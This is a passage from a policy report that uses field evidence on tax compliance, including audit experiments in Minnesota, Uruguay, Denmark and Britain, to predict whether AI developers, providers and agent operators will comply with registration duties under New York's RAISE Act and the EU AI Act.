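# Designing AI registration rules that developers follow: evidence from tax compliance

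## What AI registration rules require and what voluntary compliance means

AI registration rules are laws that require people who build, sell or use artificial intelligence to file a record with a public body stating who they are, what model or system they have, and whom to contact about it. New York has such a law for the largest developers and opened its filing portal in November 2026. The European Union has two such rules, one for high-risk AI systems and one for the general-purpose models trained with the most computing power. China's filing rules for public AI services are older than those of New York and the EU. Registers for AI agents, which are AI systems that act on their own to carry out tasks for someone, have begun to appear in Estonia and the United States.

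AI registration rules all depend on people coming forward. No government has a complete list of who trains models, sells AI products or runs agents, so a register fills up only if the right people decide to file. Tax authorities have had the same problem for generations. They have audited taxpayers at random, sent them letters, shortened their forms and offered them amnesties, and have measured in large field experiments which of these led more people to come forward. These experiments are probably the closest evidence available on how developers will respond to a duty to register, though they fit some developers much better than others.

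### Registers, notices, licences and lists

A registration duty, in the strict sense, requires a developer to file specified information, which the authority keeps on record and the developer must correct when the facts change. A notification duty only requires the developer to tell the authority that something has happened, such as a model passing a size threshold, and the authority then decides how to respond. Both rely on self-reporting and fail when a developer doesn't report, so "registration duty" can refer to both wherever the difference doesn't matter.

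Registration gives the authority information but no power to refuse, unlike licensing, where the applicant has to wait for approval.

Some listings are optional. Developers may join these directories for publicity or to reassure customers, and they break no law by staying out. Low enrollment in an optional listing means that few developers saw a point in joining, but low enrollment on a compulsory register could mean either that few developers had to register or that most of them are breaking the law, and the register alone doesn't show which.

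### New York's disclosure statement

New York's law is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025, with a memorandum objecting that its duties were broad and too vague. Senate Bill 8828 then overhauled the act to bring it closer to California's law, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's note *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois has since adopted a law too, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three state laws as rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

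Section 1428 of New York's General Business Law (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026) requires large frontier developers to register. From 1 January 2027, they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model wholly or partly in New York unless they have a current disclosure statement on file and have paid their share of the running costs. Unlike a licensing rule, section 1428 gives the state no power to reject a complete statement.

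The bill text published by the New York State Senate defines a large frontier developer by computing power and revenue. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained on broad data with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer of such a model is "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The definition also covers a company that has begun training and intends to use that much computing power, so the duty can start before the model exists. Accredited New York colleges doing academic research on AI models are exempt.

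The statement itself is short. It has to give:

- the developer's identity and every name it trades under;
- its principal address and the address of each office in New York;
- its owners: for a private company, everyone who holds five percent or more, plus everyone who held that much in the past five years; for a company whose shares trade publicly, only holders of fifty percent or more;
- three contact people, the first of whom answers questions from the state.

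Nothing on that list describes a model. Section 1428 creates a register of companies, although the office that runs it may ask for further information. The state learns about the models through other duties in the same Act: a published safety framework, a public report with each new model, a summary every three months of the risks from the developer's internal use of its models, and a report of any critical safety incident within 72 hours. These duties apply whether or not the developer has filed its disclosure statement.

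The statement lasts two years, but the developer has to renew it sooner if the model's ownership changes or if any information in the statement changes materially. A private company that raises money often could have to file again well before the two years are up because its list of owners would change.

The Department of Financial Services, which houses the new office, also charges large frontier developers the full cost of administering the Act, divided among them in pro rata shares. Section 1428 doesn't spell out the basis for the division, but whatever the basis, every developer on the list has a small financial reason to want the others on it too. If the office cost $6 million a year (an invented figure) and five developers split it equally, each would pay $1.2 million. If a sixth came forward, each would pay $1 million.

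After notice and a hearing, the office may fine a developer that doesn't register $1,000 for each day without a filing and charge it any unpaid share of the costs. The same daily fine applies to a developer that fails to correct false information. A full year without filing would bring $365,000 in fines. A large frontier developer might owe more, because the Attorney General can separately sue it for up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each repeat, if it fails to "publish or transmit" a document that the Act requires. Section 1428 uses the word "filed" and says its fines are in addition to any other penalty under the Act. A court could reasonably conclude that filing is a way of transmitting, so both penalties could apply, or that the legislature meant the daily fine for missing statements and the larger sums for missing safety documents. A state spokesperson declined to tell a reporter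 specifics about what happens to companies that don't register, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

Finally, the office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) opened its portal on 10 November 2026, a little over seven weeks before the deadline of 1 January 2027. A week later, the Attorney General, Letitia James, announced her own unit to enforce the Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

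### The two European duties

The EU's AI Act requires registration from a much larger and less well-known group. Under Article 49, a provider must register itself and its system in an EU database before putting certain high-risk systems on the market, namely those listed in Annex III, which covers sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. A provider is anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under their own name, even for free. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also includes a contested paragraph, Article 49(2), on providers who have concluded that their Annex III system is not high-risk. Public authorities that use a high-risk system must also register that use. Systems for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a closed section that only the European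 Commission and certain national authorities can open, and systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers.

The start date of the database duty is disputed. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems. Lawmakers then amended it through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July, six days before that date, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The recitals of the regulation, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), attribute the delay to late technical standards and late national arrangements for supervision, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. An independent online guide, also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI*, gives the postponement for Annex III systems as 16 months, to 2 December 2027.

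It is unclear whether the postponement of the Act's high-risk rules also delayed registration. Article 49, which requires registration, is in a different section from the rules that define high-risk systems and the technical requirements for them. On a strict reading, postponing those other sections does not delay registration, and the duty has applied since August 2026. The opposite reading seems more workable, because Article 49 binds providers of high-risk systems and the classification rules determine which systems those are. It is hard to see how a provider could breach a duty that depends on a category not yet in operation. A firm missing from the database in December 2026 may therefore be breaking the law, or it may have another year to register.

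The EU's other duty, which has applied since August 2025, is to notify the Commission of general-purpose models "with systemic risk." A model falls into this class if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of New York's threshold. The provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at the latest within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or of it becoming known that it will. So if a company settles in March on a training run of 3 × 10^25 operations that will finish in July, its deadline falls in March or April.

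In its notification, the provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument. If a provider never notifies and the Commission learns of the model some other way, the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative. It then publishes a list of the models in the class. Section 1428 gives New York developers no such way to argue that the rule shouldn't apply to them. A developer that believes it falls below one of the two thresholds just doesn't file, and the office can't tell it from one that is hiding.

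### What "voluntary" means

Tax authorities use "voluntary compliance" to mean obeying a binding duty without being individually chased or forced, although "voluntary" ordinarily means optional. The US Internal Revenue Service measures its voluntary compliance rate as the share of all tax truly owed that people pay on time, and it separately counts the money it collects later through audits and other enforcement. For decades, US courts have rejected tax protesters' argument that a "voluntary" system can't compel them to file a return.

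In New York, a developer that sees the news about the portal and files by 1 January has complied voluntarily. So has one that files grudgingly because its lawyers worry about fines, since motive doesn't matter. A developer that files in March after the office has written to it by name has also complied, but not voluntarily, because the office had to spend time on that one company. No office can write to everyone, so a register that depends on such letters will be only as complete as staffing allows.

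Compliance can fail in several ways, and a rule that deals with one may do nothing for another.

The simplest form of non-compliance is non-filing, when a developer that should register doesn't. The developer may not know about the duty, may have put it off, or may have decided to stay hidden. These cases look the same from outside, but a reminder would probably work on a developer that forgot and have little effect on one that is hiding on purpose.

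A developer that files late is a non-filer until it files. Under section 1428, one that files on 31 January 2027 is thirty days late and could owe $30,000. A statement filed on time can also go out of date if a large new investor arrives and the company doesn't renew it. The statute requires a *current* statement, so that developer is in breach even though its name is still on the published list.

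A misreporter registers but makes a false filing, which leaves something out or gets it wrong. In New York, the filing might omit a shareholder or a trading name, and in the EU it might misdescribe a system's purpose. A register can list every company and still be full of these errors, and counting the entries won't reveal them.

The hardest case to classify is a company's claim that the rule doesn't cover it. If the claim is right, the company complies by doing nothing, but otherwise it is a non-filer, even if it is sincere. Both laws leave plenty of room for such claims. In New York, a company might dispute how it should add up training operations, or whether another firm counts as an affiliate whose revenue it must include. The penalty clause also refers to "a large frontier model", a term the Act doesn't define, and a lawyer could use that gap to dispute whom the clause covers. The EU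 Act excludes scientific research, military use, testing before a product reaches the market and some open-source releases. These exclusions are legitimate, but a company that would rather not register can stretch any of them.

### Three groups, three likely failures

The people who face these duties, or may soon face them, fall into three groups that have little in common. New York's deadline hasn't yet passed and the EU's is in doubt, so there is no record of who complied. The analysis below is a judgement based on how the rules work.

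The large frontier developers are a few well-known firms. News reports on the portal named OpenAI and Anthropic before either had to file, and a reporter could easily check the published list for missing names. Failure to file therefore seems unlikely, except by a company near one of the thresholds. Revenue is counted for the preceding calendar year, so a lab that first passes $500 million during 2027 would become "large" only on 1 January 2028, and it might not notice immediately. The well-known firms are more likely to file a statement that is incomplete or let one go out of date. The ownership list is the part most likely to contain errors, because it covers five years and every investment round can change it.

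Ordinary providers are all the other companies that put an AI system on the market. Many are small, and many don't think of themselves as AI companies. The main danger is that they won't file, mostly because they don't know about the rule or sincerely believe it doesn't apply to them. In the recitals to the 2026 amendment, EU lawmakers note that most EU companies are small or medium-sized and that most of those are very small. They also admit that the Act's definition of a "safety component", one of the tests for a high-risk system, wasn't clear enough for providers to work out whether their own product met it. A system's classification also depends heavily on its intended purpose, which the provider sets in its own instructions and sales material. A firm that sells a tool for sorting job applications may describe it as office software and never look at Annex III. It's hard to say when that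 stops being an honest mistake.

Agent operators are the people and firms on whose behalf AI agents act. Neither New York's disclosure rule nor the EU database currently covers most of them. The EU duty to register the *use* of a system falls on public authorities, and the Act exempts individuals who use AI privately from the duties it places on users. Where a government does ask operators to register, failing to file is again the most likely problem, for even more mundane reasons than among ordinary providers. An agent may exist for only an afternoon, its owner may not know that it counts as an agent, and the software company, the hosting service and the person who typed the instructions could each assume that one of the others was the operator.

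### How far the tax comparison goes

Tax is a useful comparison partly because tax authorities, like AI registries, start with what people tell them. The income tax return is the standard example of a duty people fulfil by reporting information about themselves to the state.

As with tax, the filer also knows facts that the authority has to find out. A tax inspector can't see cash sales, and a state official can't see how many operations went into a training run or how many a company intends to use next spring. Both the New York and the EU thresholds depend on the number of operations. Whether a product is high-risk depends on a purpose that the seller defines. Most of tax enforcement is an attempt to close this gap in knowledge at low cost.

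There are also few people to find this out. DIGIT got its first full-time employee in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*), less than two months before its portal opened. The Attorney General's new unit had an incoming leader in mid-November and was still hiring. A small staff may be enough for a handful of frontier developers, but not for the number of firms that the EU database could cover. According to the amendment's recitals, the EU's national supervisors are behind schedule.

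One weakness of the comparison is that tax compliance involves money and registration mostly does not. A tax evader gains in proportion to what they hide, and a tax authority gains in proportion to what it finds, so audits can pay for themselves. A developer that stays off a register avoids some paperwork and scrutiny, and an official who finds it just adds an entry to the register. New York's cost shares are a partial exception, but they only fund the office. Tax studies that measure how much extra money an authority collected by sending a letter therefore don't apply very well to registration. Studies of whether people file at all apply much better, as do studies of tax duties that require only information, such as Americans' annual report of foreign bank accounts, on which no tax is due.

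Another problem is that there are too few frontier developers for the kind of field experiment used in tax research. Tax authorities can send one letter to thousands of people and a different letter to thousands more, then compare the average responses. With ten large frontier developers, an average would mean little, because a decision by one company's lawyers could lower the compliance rate from 100 to 90 percent. Evidence from small traders and the self-employed is fairly informative about ordinary providers and agent operators, but much less so about frontier firms. Studies of how large corporations deal with tax authorities are probably a better guide to those firms, though there are fewer of them.

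The last difficulty is that these duties are new. Most taxpayers have filed before. They have an accountant or software, they know roughly what happens to people who don't file, and they may know someone who was audited. Nobody has yet paid a fine under section 1428, so a developer's estimate of the risk is close to a guess, and the first cases could change that estimate a lot in either direction. Filing habits may also form slowly, because a developer that files in December 2026 and has nothing to update won't have to file again until December 2028.

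## The chance of being caught and the size of the penalty

An unregistered developer in New York can calculate its fine, at $1,000 a day, but can only guess its chance of being caught. Economists have modelled this kind of decision since the late 1960s, and most research on tax compliance still starts from their model. It predicts how a bigger fine or a higher chance of detection should affect compliance. Field experiments support some of these predictions and contradict others, and the contradictions matter for what a registry should threaten and how.

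### The model of evasion

In *Crime and punishment*, Becker (1968) analysed breaking the law as a choice in which the offender compares the gain from an offence with the punishment, weighted by the chance of suffering it. The state decides how severe to make the punishment and how much to spend on police and courts, which affects the chance of punishment. Up to a point, it can make punishment more severe instead of more likely. A 10 percent chance of a $1,000 fine and a 1 percent chance of a $10,000 fine both cost the offender $100 on average, but the larger fine needs far fewer police.

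Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied this idea to income tax in 1972. In *An Evasive Topic*, a later review of the field, Sandmo explains their model as an investment decision. Declared income is like money in a safe asset, because the tax on it is certain. Hidden income is a gamble, because the taxpayer pays nothing on it if nobody notices but pays a penalty rate, higher than the ordinary tax rate, if the tax office finds it.

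Let t be the tax rate, θ the penalty rate on hidden income and p the chance of detection. It pays to hide at least some income when

t > pθ

Suppose, for illustration, that the tax rate is 30 percent and the penalty rate is 60 percent. Declaring $1,000 costs $300. Hiding it costs $600 if the tax office finds out and nothing otherwise, so with a 20 percent chance of detection the average cost is $120. Hiding is cheaper on average whenever the chance of detection is below one half. A taxpayer who dislikes risk will hide less than one who doesn't, but Sandmo shows that even a cautious taxpayer hides something as long as hiding is cheaper on average. Raising the chance of detection or the penalty rate reduces evasion. A higher tax rate could raise or lower evasion, because it makes hiding more rewarding but also leaves the taxpayer poorer and therefore more careful.

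The model leaves out the trouble of filing, and it leaves out conscience. De Neve, Imbert and colleagues (2020), in *How to Improve Tax Compliance*, put both into a single line, which they used to plan experiments in Belgium where simpler tax letters worked and appeals to duty didn't:

t + φ(compliance) ≤ φ(non-compliance) + φ(morale)

Each term is an amount per euro of income. The left side is the tax plus the hassle of filing and paying. The right side is what the authority does to people who don't pay, plus the discomfort they feel about not paying. People comply when the left side is no larger than the right.

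### The registration condition

Registration is a yes-or-no decision, so totals replace the amounts per euro. A register takes no share of anyone's income, so the exposure cost, X, replaces the tax. X covers everything that follows from being on the register: fees, further duties, scrutiny, and disclosure to rivals or attackers. The hassle of complying becomes the filing cost, K, which is the time and money it takes to learn of the duty, understand the form and fill it in.

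De Neve and colleagues have one term for the cost of non-compliance. Splitting it into the penalty, F, and the chance of having to pay it, p, is useful because legislators set the penalty, while the chance depends mostly on staff and information. Their product is the average penalty for staying off the register. Tax morale becomes the norm cost, N, which covers guilt, shame or loss of reputation. The last term, B, is any benefit that only registered developers receive. The tax model has no equivalent, because tax evaders can use the same public services as everyone else.

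A developer that registers bears K and X and receives B. One that stays off bears pF on average, and N. Registering is no more expensive when K + X − B ≤ pF + N, and moving B to the other side gives the registration condition:

K + X ≤ pF + N + B

Here p is the developer's estimate of the chance of being caught, which may be far from the true chance. A cautious firm will also consider a 10 percent chance of losing $365,000 worse than a certain loss of $36,500, so pF understates the deterrent for most firms.

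Sandmo's review distinguishes the guilt of evading tax, which evaders feel whether or not anyone finds out, from the social stigma, which comes only with discovery. A higher chance of detection therefore increases the expected stigma as well as the expected fine.

Some of X is also hard to escape, because a developer that the state catches still has to register. Hiding often only postpones the exposure.

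The condition also assumes that the developer knows about the duty. Until the developer learns of it, neither p nor F can affect its decision.

### Two worked examples

A firm with revenue just above $500 million that stays off New York's register for all of 2027 would incur daily fines totaling $365,000, or 0.073 percent of its revenue. If the firm thinks it has a 10 percent chance of being caught (an assumed figure), its expected fine is $36,500.

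Registering could easily cost more than that. If K is $20,000 of legal time, X is the previous section's invented cost share of $1.2 million, and N and B are zero, registering costs $1.22 million. The office can recover the unpaid share from a firm it catches, so the total at stake is $1,565,000 and the expected cost of hiding is $156,500, about an eighth of the cost of registering. On money alone, the firm would register only if it put the chance of being caught at 78 percent or higher.

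Larger fines might change this. If the Attorney General's separate penalty of up to $1 million also applied in full, the firm would risk $2,565,000, and registering would be cheaper even if the firm saw only a 48 percent chance of being caught.

It is unclear whether that penalty covers a missing disclosure statement, but the wording elsewhere in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* slightly suggests that it doesn't. The penalty is for documents that a developer must "publish or transmit", and the Act uses "transmit" for the three-monthly risk summaries but "file" for the disclosure statement. Section 1427, in the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026), also ties the amount to the severity of the violation, and the legislature probably didn't intend the maximum for a missing list of addresses and shareholders. A firm's lawyers would likely plan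 around the $365,000 and treat the larger sum as a possibility.

The daily fine is the same for every developer. For one with $10 billion in revenue, a year of fines comes to less than 0.004 percent of that revenue.

Suppose a new law requires agent operators to register, and an operator who ignores it has a 0.1 percent chance of being caught and fined $500. The expected loss from ignoring the law is 50 cents. Filling in a ten-minute form costs $5 if the operator's time is worth $30 an hour. Registering is therefore worthwhile only if conscience and the benefits of registration are together worth at least $4.50 to the operator. To make registering worthwhile through deterrence alone, the government would have to raise the fine to $5,000 or the chance of being caught to 1 percent.

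Raising the chance of being caught to 1 percent may be expensive. According to Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025), the average US tax audit costs $564 by letter and $6,418 in person, and around 85 percent of audits in 2023 were done by letter. Even a letter audit therefore costs more than the $500 fine it might bring in. If there were 100,000 unregistered operators (another assumption), raising the chance from 0.1 to 1 percent would mean catching 900 more of them. At $564 a check, that would cost about $508,000 if every check found an offender and about $2.5 million if one in five did. A registry's checks could probably be cheaper than a tax audit, since it only has to establish that somebody runs an agent, but it would first have to find that person.

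### Minnesota's audit letters

In January 1995 the commissioner of the Minnesota Department of Revenue wrote to 1,724 randomly chosen taxpayers to tell them that the department would closely examine the returns they were about to file. The letter warned that the department would check both the state and the federal return, would contact taxpayers about any discrepancies and might review earlier years if it found irregularities. The department did begin examining the return of everyone who got the letter. A control group of 3,449 received no letter, and the researchers compared how each group's reported income and tax changed from 1993 to 1994. Coleman (1996), the department's project director, described the trial in *The Minnesota Income Tax Compliance Experiment*.

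Among people with incomes up to $100,000, who were 97 percent of taxpayers, the letter raised reported income by an average of $1,131 and state tax by $87. Those averages come from a sample that overrepresented low earners and business owners. Weighted to match the population, the increases were $573 and $41, and the tax increase narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

The response was largest among people with business or farm income who also paid estimated tax, which suggests that no employer was withholding tax on their earnings. Their tax rose by $186, almost 10 percent, compared with $36 for everyone else. *Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit* (Slemrod, Blumenthal and Christian, 2001) found no statistically significant effect among people without such income. The model predicts this, because an employee whose employer has already reported their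 wages has little left to hide, so the threat of an audit gives them little reason to change what they report.

Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod (1998), in *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance*, found that high earners' reported income fell sharply relative to the control group, the opposite of what the model predicts. Coleman was more cautious. Incomes over $100,000 vary so much from year to year that a comparison of averages detected no difference, but a test that gives little weight to extreme values showed a modest fall.

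The researchers' explanation is that wealthy taxpayers and their advisers see an audit as a negotiation. In Tax Notes' summary, the return they file is a starting point for an eventual compromise, so someone who knows that an examiner is coming has a reason to leave room for concessions. This is a guess about motives that the experiment did not test directly, but it fits how expensive professional advice tends to work.

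Some smaller results also conflict with simple deterrence. Middle-income business owners who got the letter were more likely to file late (8.2 percent, compared with 4.9 percent in the control group). Taxpayers who had paid a federal penalty the year before reported $6,324 less income after the threat than similar people in the control group, which Coleman called puzzling. He also found no effect on farmers, landlords or people with income from partnerships and small corporations. With this many subgroups, a few of these findings could be due to chance.

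The larger limitation for AI registers is that everyone in the sample had filed a tax return the year before. The department knew their names and addresses and was testing whether they would report more honestly. The experiment is therefore good evidence about developers who register but leave things out, and weaker evidence about developers who never register.

### Uruguay's scarecrows

The Minnesota experiment showed that a near-certain audit changes what most people report. It couldn't show whether people respond to the odds of an audit, which matters for a registry that can check only a few developers. *Tax Audits as Scarecrows* (Bergolo, Ceni and colleagues, 2019) tested this with Uruguay's tax authority and 20,440 small and medium-sized firms that paid value added tax (VAT). Every firm got a letter in 2015. One version contained only routine information, and another added the chance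 of an audit within three years and the typical fine. To vary those two numbers without lying, the researchers calculated them for each firm from a random sample of fifty similar firms. Depending on the sample, a firm might read that its chance of an audit was 2 percent or 25 percent.

Adding the audit figures raised VAT payments by 7.0 percent over the next year compared with the basic letter. By the paper's estimate, this is equivalent to cutting evasion by about a quarter. In the second year the effect was half as large and no longer statistically significant.

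Firms did not respond to the size of the numbers, although the results so far fit the standard model. Those that read a low chance of an audit increased their payments about as much as those that read a high one, and the size of the fine, which ranged from 15 to 68 percent of the evaded tax, made no difference either. The model, adjusted to match Uruguay's actual evasion rate, predicted that each extra percentage point in the chance of an audit would raise payments by around 4.5 percent. The estimated effect was very slightly below zero, and the data rule out anything above about 0.4 percent.

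In a separate trial, the authority told some high-risk firms that they had a 25 percent chance of an audit the following year and others that they had a 50 percent chance, and it committed itself to auditing at those rates. Firms with the higher odds paid roughly 5 percent more by the paper's estimate, but the difference isn't statistically distinguishable from zero. The paper's interpretation is that firms didn't respond. A small response is also possible, though it would be far smaller than the model predicts.

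Nine months after the letters, a survey asked owners how likely an audit was. The true figure was about 11.7 percent. Owners who had received no audit figures put it at 40.7 percent on average, and those who had received them put it at 35.2 percent. The letter had made their overestimate smaller, so according to the model they should have paid less tax, but they paid more. The researchers conclude that an official letter about audits frightens people, and that frightened people don't calculate.

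The survey is the weakest part of the study. Only 502 answers went into the comparison, and about 42 percent of the owners without audit figures answered exactly 50 percent, which can mean they had no idea. Without those answers, the average estimate is still 34.1 percent, three times the true chance. The paper also acknowledges that owners who had started paying properly might have sensibly lowered their estimate of the chance of an audit, which would explain the drop without any irrationality.

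*How to Improve Small Firms' Payroll Tax Compliance* reached a different conclusion about the odds of an audit. It reports a trial that told small firms in a middle-income country that their chance of an audit was 1, 10, 40 or 60 percent, whereas *Tax Audits as Scarecrows* covered small differences and, in the high-risk group, a doubling. A high chance had about 1.5 times the effect of moral appeals, and results from a version with deliberately vague odds suggested that psychology played only a minor part. People probably ignore the difference between 8 and 15 percent and notice the difference between 1 and 60, but the evidence doesn't settle it.

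### Why people pay more than the odds justify

The basic model greatly overpredicts VAT evasion in Uruguay. A firm that evades a dollar of VAT has an 11.7 percent chance of having to repay it plus a fine of about 31 cents, so evading costs it 15 cents on average. At those odds, the model predicts that firms will evade all their VAT, but the estimated evasion rate is 26 percent. Sandmo makes the same point about income tax in general. With a penalty rate of twice the tax rate, it would take an audit rate of 50 percent to keep everyone honest, and realistic audit rates are well below 10 percent.

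Overestimating the risk of being caught, as the Uruguayan owners did, only partly explains why people comply. Even with a perceived chance of 40.7 percent, evading a dollar of tax has an expected cost of about 53 cents, so evasion would still save money on average.

A better reply, at least for wage earners, is that the audit rate understates their chance of being caught. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez, whose audit experiment in Denmark is the best-known test of this, point out that when employers and banks report income directly, the tax office finds any discrepancy by matching records. The chance of detection is then close to 100 percent even if the office audits almost nobody. In Uruguay, the tax authority could check firms' VAT invoices only during an audit, so matching can't explain why those firms paid.

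Norms are the remaining factor. Sandmo describes an evader's bad conscience as a "conscience tax" that adds to the expected penalty. The conscience tax explains why many people don't evade at all, but it doesn't change how those who do evade respond to enforcement.

Bergolo and colleagues calculated how large these extra forces would have to be to match the 26 percent evasion rate. Firms would need either to face an extra 57.5 percent chance of detection by some means other than an audit, or to get about 20 cents' worth of satisfaction from a sense of duty for each dollar of tax they paid. Both seem high, which may be why the researchers prefer fear as an explanation.

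AI registers can't count on all of this. Developers may well overestimate the risk at first, because the duty is new and the fines are in the news. But no employer or bank tells New York's office who trained a model, so the register lacks the high detection rate that leads wage earners to comply. People also grow up with the idea that everyone should pay tax, while hardly anyone grew up feeling obliged to register an AI model. Low fines and few inspectors will probably work less well for a register than for income tax, except with developers so prominent that anyone would notice if they hadn't registered.

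### What a check does to later behaviour

Researchers use random audits to study how people respond to an actual check rather than a letter warning of one, because they can compare the people audited with similar people who weren't. In Britain, more than 53,000 random audits of income tax returns raised what people reported for at least five years afterward. The extra tax in those years came to one and a half times what the audits themselves brought in. The effect faded over time, and faster for kinds of income that vary more from year to year.

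US audits had a similar but less durable effect. DeBacker, Heim and colleagues (2018), in *Once Bitten, Twice Shy*, studied random audits from 2006 to 2009 and found that audited taxpayers paid substantially more in the following years. The increase was brief for income that no third party reported. People with volatile incomes soon went back to reporting as they had before, and sophisticated taxpayers responded less.

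A reasonable explanation is that the tax office also learns from an audit. Once an inspector has seen a steady source of income, the taxpayer can't quietly drop it from the next return, whereas irregular income is as hidden as it was before. A company's existence is similarly steady. Once an office has found an unregistered developer, it knows whom to write to if the registration lapses, so one discovery should have a lasting effect on whether that developer is registered. It won't help much with facts that keep changing, such as shareholders or new products. Short-lived AI agents are the extreme case, because by the time anyone has found one there may be nothing left to register.

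Checks can also teach people that checks are weak. In *Behavioral responses to taxpayer audits*, a study of random inquiries in the UK, taxpayers complied less after inspectors cleared them and more after inspectors caught them. In a laboratory experiment, Kasper and Alm's *Audits, Audit Effectiveness, and Post-audit Tax Compliance* varied how much of the hidden income an audit uncovered. Later compliance rose after audits that found most of it and fell after audits that missed it. Laboratory games are a rough guide, since *Tax compliance after an audit* (2022) notes that real taxpayers think they can reduce their audit risk by declaring more, while in the standard game the risk doesn't depend on the player's behaviour. Still, both the field and laboratory results suggest that a careless check can be worse than none. If New York's office asks a company about its training operations and accepts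 a vague answer, the company learns that it can get by with vague answers.

Being caught may improve compliance more than being fined. In Norway, taxpayers whom random audits caught misreporting one item on their return complied better for the next six years, even though they paid no penalty.

Large companies behave differently again. *Legal Enforcement and Corporate Behavior* (DeBacker, Heim and colleagues, 2015) found that US corporations gradually became more aggressive in their tax planning for a few years after an audit, then cut back sharply. The paper attributes this to strategy and to changing beliefs about risk. A recently audited company may assume that the next audit is some way off, then grow careful again as it comes due. These companies' situation is closer to a frontier developer's than anything in the Minnesota or Uruguay trials, though tax planning is often legal, unlike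 failing to register.

### When announcing the odds could backfire

If an office with few staff publishes a plan to check, say, 2 percent of AI providers each year, that figure replaces the developer's own guess for p in the registration condition. Developers who had been guessing 40 percent would then have less reason to register.

The Uruguayan letters did the same thing and payments still went up. But those were certified letters from the tax authority, addressed to the recipient by name, and a figure on a web page or in a trade magazine may not cause the same fear. Fear also seems to wear off within a couple of years. A corrected belief about the odds might last longer, so the announcement could reduce compliance after good early results. Nobody has tested this for long enough to know.

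Announcing checks also goes wrong if the office doesn't carry them out. A promise to check half of all applicants is expensive to keep, and developers who talk to one another will notice if the checks don't happen. Advance warning gives large firms' lawyers time to prepare an opening position, which was the problem in Minnesota.

Publishing the odds of being checked makes more sense when they are high. An office that will look into every company that appears to exceed a threshold should say so. When the odds are low, an office can instead explain how it chooses whom to check. One of the Uruguayan letters truthfully said that evading taxes doubled the chance of an audit, without stating the overall chance. It raised payments by 7.1 percent, as much as the letter with the figures. A registry could similarly announce that it first checks companies that sell AI products but aren't registered,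 provided that it does.

### What this predicts for each group

A well-known frontier developer that failed to file would have a near 100 percent chance of being caught, well above the 78 percent in the worked example, and the reputational damage would probably be worse than the fine. A lab close to the revenue threshold has the strongest financial reason not to file, because the cost share could be many times its expected fine.

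A large firm that leaves a former shareholder off its statement is much less likely to be noticed than one that doesn't register at all. The results for high earners in Minnesota and for corporations after an audit both suggest that a general threat won't produce fuller answers from organisations with good lawyers, and could produce narrower ones. New York's office would probably improve accuracy more by checking a handful of statements line by line than by raising the daily fine.

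Ordinary providers look most like the small firms in Uruguay and the self-employed in Minnesota. Sending named providers a letter that mentions checks and penalties should raise compliance modestly, perhaps by 5 to 10 percent based on the tax results, and the letters would need repeating because the effect fades. The rise could be larger if many providers hadn't heard of the duty to register, since the letter would inform them of it as well as warn them about penalties. But the authority can write only to companies it has already found. Inspectors in Brazil have got some informal firms to register by visiting them, but visits are slower and more expensive than letters, and few AI regulators have the staff for them.

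Any fine that a legislature would plausibly impose on private individuals would do almost nothing to deter agent operators, because their expected loss would be only cents. Raising the chance of being caught would mean finding people who may not know that they run an agent. An official letter might frighten operators into overreacting to a tiny risk, as it did Uruguayan shopkeepers, but the government would first need a list of operators.

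## Reports and checks by cloud providers, platforms and customers

A government that has no list of AI developers can ask the businesses that deal with them. Cloud companies know who rents their machines, app stores know who sells through them, and payment firms know whose sales they process. Tax authorities collect most of their money using similar reports from employers and banks about what people earned.

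Third-party reports raise p, the chance of detection, without more inspectors. Gatekeepers refuse to serve unregistered developers. A developer then has to register to do business at all, so the value of that business becomes part of B, the benefit of registering. The tax evidence is mostly about reports. For gatekeepers, two useful cases are China's rules for AI services and the register of clinical trials.

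### The Danish audits

*Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) analysed an experiment on a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish income tax filers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and audited none of the others. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves.

The Danish tax authority largely fills in tax returns using figures from employers, banks and pension funds, and taxpayers then correct or add to them. Someone hiding a salary has to delete a number the authority already holds, while someone hiding cash from a weekend job can leave it off the return.

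The audits found evasion on about 0.3 percent of the income that third parties had reported and around 40 percent of self-reported income. Overall evasion was only about 2 percent of income because third parties reported some 95 percent of all income. The true rate for self-reported income is probably higher, since the audits can't have caught everything.

Some of the gap probably exists because people who want to cheat choose work that lets them. But the same people often reported their wages correctly and their side income falsely, and how much of someone's income was self-reported predicted evasion better than their age, sex or other personal characteristics did. Danes therefore seem to comply mostly because they are unable to cheat, not because they are especially unwilling.

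The effects of the letters fit this reading, since they raised self-reported income but not income reported by third parties. A letter saying an audit was certain also had a larger effect than one giving a 50% chance, so the Danes, unlike the Uruguayan firms, did respond to the odds of an audit, at least when the odds differed that much.

### Misreporting by how visible the income is

American figures show the same pattern in more detail. The IRS's *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024) groups income by "visibility", meaning how much of it someone other than the taxpayer reports or withholds tax from.

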